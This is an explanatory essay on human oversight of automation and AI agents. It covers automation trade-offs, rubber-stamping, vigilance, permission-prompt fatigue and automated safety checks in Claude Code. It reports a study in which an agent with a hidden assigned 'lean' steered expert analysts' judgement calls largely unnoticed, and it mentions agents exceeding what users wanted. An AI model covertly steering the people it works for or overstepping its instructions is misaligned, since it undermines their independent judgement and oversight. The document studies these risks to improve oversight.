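In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary, of 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. More automation meant the machine did more within one of the four stages of a task, or took over a later stage. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the pattern they found the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In one of their examples, more automation in a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation should make them faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them worse off when it fails.

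The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely the results followed the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 would mean that scores always rose with more automation, and −1 that they always fell.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
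| Performance after people took over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistent the pattern was, but not how much worse people performed. A correlation of −0.34 could reflect a delay of two seconds or a complete failure to cope.

The trade-off appeared strongest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose for themselves stay aware of the situation and can carry on when the machine stops. If they are right, Russia's pilot projects, which automate the early stages of budgeting, should be safer than a system that recommends a budget.

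But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and members of the same research team ran both. Analysis is also hard to separate from choice in a ministry, because a system that offers the minister three budgets has already done much of the choosing.

Five of the eleven experiments pointed to a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two pointed to a gain. One of the gains came from Endsley's own later work with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). A machine that takes over routine work can free people to watch what is happening around them, at least until they have other tasks to attend to.

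### Nuclear crews who kept track

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews carried out operating procedures with the help of a computerised system, which had four settings from manual to highly automated. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the fault became more serious as other things went wrong in the plant. The crew could deal with it by closing a second valve.

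Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected harm to the crews' performance during the fault and the expected change in workload did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. Their doubts had been growing for years, and they called four studies their "road to disillusionment" in a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which listed simulator experiments on automation going back to 1997.

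Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant broke while the computerised procedures kept working, and good software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also criticised the measure of awareness, in which operators judged how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

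Jamieson and Skraaning answered some of this criticism. They added data from two more scenarios, making the test considerably more sensitive, and still found no effect on response time or performance. They also noted that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself relied on indirect signs of awareness, such as people's errors. They thought unfamiliarity with the new system might explain the crews' own reports.

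The most important objection for high-level decisions is that the automation never failed. The nuclear experiment gives some reason to expect that experienced officials would cope if a large bank collapsed while the ministry's AI was working well, perhaps better than they would without the AI. It provides much less evidence about how they would do if the AI had wrongly struck out the flood defences, because their information would then come from the same system that made the error.

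### Whether leaders are experts or beginners

Trained pilots can lose track too, not just students. By one count, out-of-the-loop or awareness problems played a part in 58% of a set of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. That count comes from a defender of the lumberjack effect, though, and accident records can't show how often experts lose track, because they leave out all the flights on which a crew noticed a problem and dealt with it.

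Researchers can test whether beginners are a fair substitute for professionals. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks and then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator. A similar check for ministers would be much harder, because no agreed simulator of a finance ministry exists and few ministers would have time to take part.

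Leaders also differ from nuclear crews in more than experience. A licensed operator knows one plant in detail, practises faults in a simulator and follows procedures that others have tested. A minister may have thirty years in politics but be new to the finance ministry, and may never have practised what to do when the budget system is wrong. In relation to that system, the minister is closer to the student. When the AI's account looks odd, the person to rely on is probably the senior official who has run the budget office for a decade and whose knowledge is closer to the operator's.

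The students in these experiments had one advantage over most leaders: the automation usually failed several times in one session. People often miss the first failure and do better at catching later ones. A minister who sees one budget a year may face the first serious failure with no warning that such failures happen.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers to find out which findings might apply to office work. It cautions that most of the research concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and that the results don't transfer directly. The review also found that people may take longer to resume control when they feel no time pressure or when they are doing several things at once, so slow decisions may not always be safer. For example, a ministry that has six weeks to re-examine a budget may spend most of that time on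 other work.

### When the same AI writes the briefing

A pilot who doubts the autopilot can look out of the window or check another instrument, but a minister has to learn about the state of the country's hospitals, roads and rivers from briefings. If the AI that recommends a budget also writes the briefing and frames the options, it supplies all three levels of the minister's situation awareness: the facts to notice, what they mean and what will follow from them.

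An error then becomes harder to see as it spreads. Once the system has wrongly marked the flood defences as a duplicate, the briefing shows no gap in flood protection, none of the options includes money for them, and the forecast includes no extra flood damage. A careful minister who checks the recommendation against the briefing will find that they agree, because both reflect the same mistake, and may end up more confident than someone who checked nothing.

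Organisations can drift into letting AI make their decisions without choosing to. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a decision often automate it unintentionally. When the AI replaces people's analysis, the decision-maker risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. A ministry might first ask an AI to shorten its briefings, then to add the main options, and then to say which is best. Each request saves time, and nobody decides that the ministry should stop doing its own analysis.

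Failures can also go unnoticed when AI agents carry out long tasks. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes how an agent can fail when it turns a goal into a plan and again when it carries out the plan. Even when the agent seems to succeed, it may have lost important information or cut corners. Data & Society argues more generally that smoother systems make failures harder to notice. Suppose an agent can't open one region's spreadsheet and uses last year's figures instead. The finished briefing can read just as smoothly as one with the right figures, whereas a tired human analyst might leave a gap, a clumsy sentence or an apologetic note in the margin that could prompt a question.

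There is less direct evidence on how AI-written summaries affect their readers. Profeti and Pinzauti (2026), in a master's thesis on generative AI at work, propose that summaries may change what people take in, how they look for information and how confidently they act. They also note that the link from individual memory to professional decisions and governance is still poorly specified. The experiments on failed automation make the danger plausible, but they don't show how large it is for a minister reading a ten-page brief.

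In most ministries, a team of analysts works between the AI and the minister. The analysts may depend heavily on the AI, and the minister then receives a more abstract version of their work. In *Designing for Oversight* (2026), Ranjani Narayanan and Karen Feigh investigated how AI dependency and information abstraction together affect people who supervise decision-making teams. Gaube and colleagues cite that study among work on why modern AI systems need new forms of oversight.

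The two factors call for different responses. If a minister misses an error because the analysts copied the AI's conclusion, a longer briefing will repeat the error. The ministry needs somebody to do part of the analysis independently. If the analysts found the error but left it out when they cut forty pages to two, the minister needs more detail, or at least a rule about which doubts the short version must include. Officials who know only that the minister was badly informed can't tell which problem to fix.

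### What a minister needs that the AI did not prepare

Nobody expects a minister to read every bid, but *Position* (2026), a paper on the human side of AI oversight, proposes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding of a task that a person must keep to oversee it meaningfully. The paper argues that teaching people to use AI tools doesn't address the problem, because knowing the interface doesn't improve their reasoning about the subject. A finance minister could take an excellent course on the budget system and still not know whether the figure for hospitals is absurd.

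The threshold is hard to measure, but ordinary questions give a rough idea. Can the minister explain, without consulting the system, who loses most under the recommended budget? Can a company director name the assumption that would make a proposed merger fail if it proved false? A person who can't answer may still have chosen well, but would struggle to tell when the choice started to go wrong.

To notice what the recommended budget leaves out, the minister needs a complete list of the large bids, sent directly by the departments, with one line and one amount for each. Comparing the list with the budget would show that the flood defences were missing. For smaller bids, an official could draw twenty rejected ones at random and give the minister the original wording. The draw has to be random because examples picked by the AI would reflect its own view of what matters.

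Understanding requires contact with people whose knowledge of the subject doesn't come from the system. A hospital manager, for example, can explain why a ward that looks half empty on paper can't close. For projection, it helps to have a separate forecast based on different data and methods, such as one from a central bank or an independent budget office. A second AI model may also help, but it can easily repeat the first one's mistake if it works from the same files. Even a rough estimate by hand can be useful if it differs enough from the AI's figure to make somebody ask why.

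Giving people more material does not necessarily improve their judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct, with various kinds of help from an AI. They tended to rely on the AI too much when they saw its overall verdict together with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Less leading kinds of help misled them less. But when they saw only search results, or a debate, they did no better or worse than with no help, and may have ignored the material. Checking a sentence is far simpler than judging a budget, but the result is a reason to doubt that a pile of raw documents would give the minister a useful independent source of information.

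The order of reading may also matter. A minister who reads the list of bids and the outside forecast and settles on rough priorities before opening the AI's recommendation has done some of the active work that Endsley and Kiris thought people lose under automation. This would take an hour or two rather than weeks, but it may not teach officials as much as building the whole budget once did.

The easiest independent source to consult may be the department that lost its flood defences. But it has a reason to exaggerate, so the minister will still need someone who can go and inspect the river.

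## Approving decisions that are almost always right

Checking a single line of an AI-written budget can mean sending someone to inspect a river for a day, so a finance ministry has to choose which recommendations to check. If nearly all of them are right, a conscientious official may sensibly decide to check none. Even without laziness, then, a sound calculation or the ordinary limits of attention can lead to rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have changed the outcome.

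### When checking stops paying

A check is worth making if it saves more, on average, than it costs:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error, *L* is the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI recommends grants and an official reviews them. The AI is wrong in 1% of cases, checking catches 60% of the errors, a missed error costs €50,000, and each check takes €200 worth of the official's time. A check saves €300 on average, which is more than it costs, so the official should check every grant. If a new version of the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, a check saves only €150, and the official should stop checking because each check costs more than it saves.

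| Per decision | AI wrong in 1% of cases | AI wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from a check | €300 | €150 |
| Cost of a check | €200 | €200 |
| Sensible policy | check | approve unchecked |
| Loss from missed errors | €200 | €250 |
| Total cost | €400 | €250 |

The better AI saves the ministry time, but more of its mistakes get through. The ministry gains overall, though the people harmed by the mistakes may not be the ones who benefit from the saved time.

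With these figures, checking costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.67%. If people stop checking at that point, the loss from missed errors rises from €133 to €333 per decision. It doesn't return to €133 until the error rate falls to about 0.27%.

A check may be worth less to the official than to the ministry, because the official spends time on it but seldom bears the loss from an error. If a missed error causes the official only €5,000 worth of trouble, a check is worth €30 to them even at the higher error rate, and it takes time they need for other files.

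The formula also treats each decision separately, but checking one grant gives the ministry information about the AI too. If the official stops checking and a software update then raises the error rate to 3%, the ministry may not find out for a long time. Some random checks are therefore worth making even when each one, taken alone, costs more than it saves.

### Rare and very large losses

The average loss per error can obscure a few very large losses. If one in every hundred of the AI's errors cost €5 million rather than €50,000, the average would roughly double, to €99,500. At the lower error rate, a check would then save about €299, so checking would be worth the cost again.

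The official is unlikely to learn this from experience. An error of that size would occur once in 20,000 decisions, or about every twenty years for someone who handles a thousand grants a year, so for most of the official's career checking would seem like a waste of time.

In this case, checking saves more than it costs only if it finds the very large errors. If it finds 60% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of the very large ones, the saving drops to about €174, which is less than the check costs. Very large errors may well be harder to find, because they can come from an assumption that affects all of the AI's work. A wrong forecast of interest rates, for example, might not look odd in any single grant. The ministry would then need a different kind of check, such as an independent forecast.

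Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt a company, since time saved on other decisions would never make up for it.

Mistakes in high-level decisions usually cause large losses, so leaders have much less excuse than the grants official for skipping a review. A bad merger might cost a company €500 million, and the AI might be wrong in 0.5% of such cases. If a review would find 60% of those errors, the board should be willing to spend up to €1.5 million on it. But if the directors understand so little that they would find only 1%, their review is worth no more than €25,000.

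### Attention over time and rare errors

The chance of finding an error also changes. It falls as people tire, and it falls as errors become rarer.

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described had appeared in the first major laboratory studies of long watches, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth began publishing in 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in attention, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. On some tasks the decline can begin within five minutes, according to later work cited in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*. Researchers still disagree about whether tired people become worse at telling signals from noise, become more reluctant to report a signal, or stop looking.

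People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searching for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

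Experts have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 scans as a single set. In their daily work, where cancer was rare, the hospital's specialists had missed a much higher share of the cancers than the six did in this set, where half the scans showed cancer.

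*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one, but rarity had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from harmless items. Immediate feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report a target, probably because it kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be weaker than the average.

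*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. The two explanations are hard to separate, because someone who has stopped looking also reports fewer targets.

These percentages don't carry over to a ministry, because reading a proposal is very different from scanning an image, but the reluctance probably does. An official who has seen a hundred sound proposals will reasonably expect the next one to be sound, and will want a stronger reason to object. If this lowered the chance of finding an error from 60% to 40%, checking the grants would barely break even at the 1% error rate.

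There are two reasons to expect ministers to do better than people in a laboratory. They rarely get immediate feedback, and immediate feedback made the problem worse in the experiments. They also usually care about the result. Kunar and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task, and cite evidence that radiologists reading real breast scans may not show the usual decline over time.

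### One dangerous command in a long session

Software developers who work with AI agents approve far more decisions in a day than a minister does, so they are a useful group for studying these effects. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode a second AI system checks Claude Code's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this automated check with human approval.

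A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

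Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

These results also suggest that a human reviewer would add little to the automated check. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

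However, the testers had little to lose, while a developer who could wipe out their own company's database has a much stronger reason to read the prompt. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If testers who were already hasty were more likely to see it late, part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Anthropic sells the product that did better. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a system that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly answers the second objection. In a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. However, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic advised against using it to replace careful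 human review of high-stakes systems.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the study, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he pointed out that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks.

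People do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught roughly two-thirds of them. The players were volunteers who knew to look for threats, so the rarity of threats may explain only part of the gap between them and Anthropic's testers.

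### Single permissions and whole plans

If reviewers' attention runs out, it may be better to ask them fewer questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. The second system's reviewer may be too tired to notice a dangerous request, even though most people would think that system safer.

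Claude Code's usage data seem to support asking users fewer, larger questions. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People might judge plans better because they have more to gain from reading them, since a wrong plan can waste hours of work. Most people also find a plan easier to follow than a line of code, and see too few plans to tire of them.

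But users may reject a plan without finding an error in it, because they have changed their mind or noticed that their original request left something out. Plans also probably fail to match what users want more often than single commands are dangerous. Anthropic did not plant bad plans to test whether users would catch them, so the 39% doesn't show that users find a larger share of the errors in plans than in commands.

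An experiment on general rules gives some reason for doubt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote permission rules in advance with people who approved actions case by case. The rule-writers blocked fewer of the actions in which the agent went too far. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in their group, only 15 ran automatically. Users approved the other 133 themselves after their own rules had sent the decision back to them. Writing a rule is different from reviewing a plan, but the rule-writers made the larger choice first and were still not careful about the smaller ones.

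Some agent products already ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among methods developers are adopting in place of simple approve-or-reject prompts.

A minister would probably think harder about three complete budgets than about thousands of spending lines, just as developers seem to think harder about plans than about individual steps. But a sensible plan can contain a bad step, and a minister who reviews only a budget's main priorities may miss a bad spending line.

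Presenting evidence better may help reviewers judge both plans and single steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), showing reviewers the relevant evidence at all accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Adding a summary of the action's consequences was associated with a further reduction and faster decisions, though with wide uncertainty. Reviewers who rely on such a summary have to trust it, however, and the paper recommends a follow-up study with deliberately wrong summaries.

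### Recruiters with a better AI

The formula suggests that people will put in less effort as an AI improves. Dell'Acqua tested this on professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper. In the paper's model, a recruiter can either follow the AI or spend a fixed amount of effort to find the right answer for certain, and does so only when enough doubt remains. The recruiter checks everything when the AI is useless and doesn't need to check when it is perfect, so in the model the final decisions are worst somewhere in between. Real recruiters can't find the right answer for certain, so a better AI may not harm their decisions as much.

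In the experiment, 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging by mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each decision had a right answer. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

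The table shows estimates for the last 32 applications, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's own accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| about 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| about 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| perfect | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent about eleven seconds less on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and they followed the AI's advice more often. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the clearest effect was that the weaker AI made people work harder. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not clearly differ.

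The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance. A difference appeared only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, and even there it was borderline. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary by the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time spent but not for accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The instructions for the two AIs also differed in how warmly they praised the system, so the percentages may not have caused the effect.

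Collins also points out that recruiters using the 85%-accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done far better on this task by approving every recommendation. They rejected about 26% of the recommendations although only 15% were wrong, which means they rejected at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100.

### How to read an approval rate

A careful reviewer of a good system will approve nearly everything, so a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Suppose again that the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and that a careful official finds 60% of its errors and never rejects a sound proposal. That official approves 99.4% of proposals, while someone who signs without reading approves 100%. The careful official has a 55% chance of approving a hundred proposals in a row and a 5% chance of approving 500 in a row. A minister who signs only three budgets leaves too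 short a record to show whether they reviewed them carefully. The same caution applies in places such as welfare offices to override rates, the share of a machine's recommendations that people change or reject.

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is just as ambiguous on its own, since most of the requests were probably safe. The planted command is better evidence, because 86% of testers approved it when they should have refused. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, an organisation needs some cases where it already knows the answer. Planting such cases may also help keep reviewers alert.

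People who approve everything may have different reasons, and a manager who sees only the approvals can't tell a sensible choice from exhaustion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked. One interviewee became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

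Approval rates also leave out people who have turned off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so the 97% approval rate doesn't include them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had allowed actions without a prompt.

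A low approval rate doesn't prove good oversight either. In Wauters's game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Many of the other players who caught every threat had refused nearly everything.

It is more useful to see how the approval rate changes. If an official approves 96% of proposals in the morning and all of them after four o'clock, with the same mix of proposals, tiredness is probably affecting the decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how acceptance shifts with fatigue. A rate that rises as proposals become more complicated is also suspicious, because harder cases should give a careful reader more to question.

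Records of what reviewers did can sometimes show whether they examined a decision. If an official signed a grant without opening the file, they did not examine it, whatever the approval rate. But an official who opens the file may still not examine it well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault.

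## Following the AI on judgement calls with no agreed right answer

Researchers can test reviewers with planted errors only when a decision has a right answer, and many high-level decisions don't have one. Suppose an AI recommends flood defences and the minister would otherwise have chosen a new railway. Both may be good uses of the money, and later events will not prove either choice wrong.

The standard measures of over-reliance don't work when there is no agreed right answer. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, so researchers can measure it only if they know which advice was wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) points out that the usual idea of appropriate reliance also assumes a correct answer. These measures would therefore record no errors for a minister who accepted every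 AI recommendation on matters of judgement.

The minister's approval rate doesn't help much either, because the same facts may have led the minister and the AI to the same choice.

### A coin flip in place of a right answer

A randomised trial can test whether an AI influences people's decisions or they already agree with it. Researchers pick a decision with two defensible options and flip a coin for each participant to decide which one the AI will favour. For example, some ministers would work with an AI that favours flood defences, and others with one that favours a railway. Because the ministers are assigned by chance, a large difference between the two groups' choices must come from the AI's preference. The researchers don't need to know which option is better.

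The effect of the AI's preference on the choice of flood defences is:

*effect* = (share choosing them when the AI favours them) − (share choosing them when the AI favours the railway)

If 86% of ministers choose the defences in the first group and 14% in the second, the effect is 72 percentage points. Assuming that nobody picks an option to defy the AI, 72% of the ministers would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way. The other 28% would have made the same choice regardless, and half of them happen to agree with the AI. So ministers' choices can match the AI's preference 86% of the time while that preference determines 72% of the decisions. If the AI had no influence, their choices would still match its preference half the time.

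### Fifty analysts and a farm advice service

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when an expert works with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still makes the important decisions about what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another.

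Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* ("AI quietly leads experts astray", 2026). The participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour.

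The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | crop yield per hectare | yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | their levels of productivity, adjusted for differences between them | how much each group changed over time |
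| Which farms to assess | all members | only farms enrolled in the service |
| How much each farm counts | in proportion to its production | the same as any other |
| What to recommend | close the service | extend it |

The first four can affect whose interests count, even though they look technical. Weighting farms by their production, for instance, may make a service that mainly helps small farms look like a failure.

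For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received this preference, or "lean", in hidden instructions. It also had instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing") reports that among participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed.

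The table gives the four effects the researchers had registered in their analysis plan. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the lean had no effect.

| What the lean might change | Effect, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
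| Recommending a policy that the participant's own estimate did not support | +23 | 0.110 |

The trial has several weaknesses. It used one task with invented data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the two borderline results.

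IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how well participants resisted following the AI. With only 50 participants, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

### Four small choices and one large one

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. An effect of 17 points means that participants followed its lean roughly 58% of the time. The true effect could be zero or fairly large, because each participant made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions, which leaves much less data. The board's threshold may also have helped participants resist the agent's influence, since an analyst with an estimate of 1% has an obvious reason to recommend closing the service, whichever way the agent leans.

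But the estimate depended on the earlier decisions. Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each participant's recommendation using only the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. The explanation is that someone who controls how an organisation measures a programme can often control whether it passes.

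A finance minister might ignore the AI's advice on a hospital programme and decide entirely on the evidence. But the minister is still following the AI on a judgement call if the budget system chose whether to count patients treated or money saved.

Most checks on AI work would miss this. KIberblick observes that a reviewer who only looks for errors will find none, because neither option was wrong. To notice the influence, the reviewer would have to rerun the analysis with the other options and see whether the recommendation changed.

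### Agreement that looks like independent judgement

Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had always followed the lean were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

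Some press reports overstated the evidence by taking this as proof that experts follow AI without realising it. The participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Analysts justifying a statistical method also normally explain its merits without saying who first suggested it, so not mentioning the agent doesn't show that participants had forgotten its role. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded by the agent or simply went along with it.

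Either way, an outsider can learn very little about the agent's influence from their explanations. Turner makes a similar point about asking people how much they relied on AI. An official may give a minister an excellent reason for measuring hospitals by patients treated, but the minister can't tell from the reason alone whether the official weighed both measures or repeated the case for one. A signature on a report therefore becomes weaker evidence that someone has made an independent judgement.

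### Whether the analysts were right to follow

Following the agent is easier to defend than the 86% suggests. Both options were defensible by design, so an analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting either. The agent also seems to have helped. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

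Few participants worked without the agent, and the researchers did not choose them at random, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. We can't tell from the comparison how many flaws the agent prevented. Still, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that the analysts would have done better by rejecting the agent altogether.

People can also make worse decisions by trusting AI too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that read scans better than two-thirds of the radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode its confident predictions, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected too many correct recommendations.

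But later tests may confirm a diagnosis made from a scan. An agent's excellent code does not prove that farms should count in proportion to their production. The analysts had good reason to trust the agent's code, and some may have extended that trust to questions where they had much less reason to trust it.

How the agent influenced people also matters. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. The agent in the trial mostly persuaded, since it gave honest arguments and participants could have asked for the other side at any time.

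In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side in 77% of decisions, so many people may have had no view of their own to abandon. It rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option. For example, an analyst who hears only the arguments for weighting farms by production can examine each one and still not realise what small farms could lose.

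On balance, it was reasonable for the analyst to follow the agent on any one of the four choices, but much less reasonable to let it make all four without checking their combined effect. The board had hired an analyst partly to judge how much the conclusion depended on such choices. An analyst can't warn the board that another respectable method gives the opposite answer if the analyst doesn't know it does.

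Expertise probably gives people more protection when an AI agent makes an error than when it suggests a sound method that favours one side. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company sets for job applicants. People who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and used their knowledge to check the agent's work, and finished less as a result.

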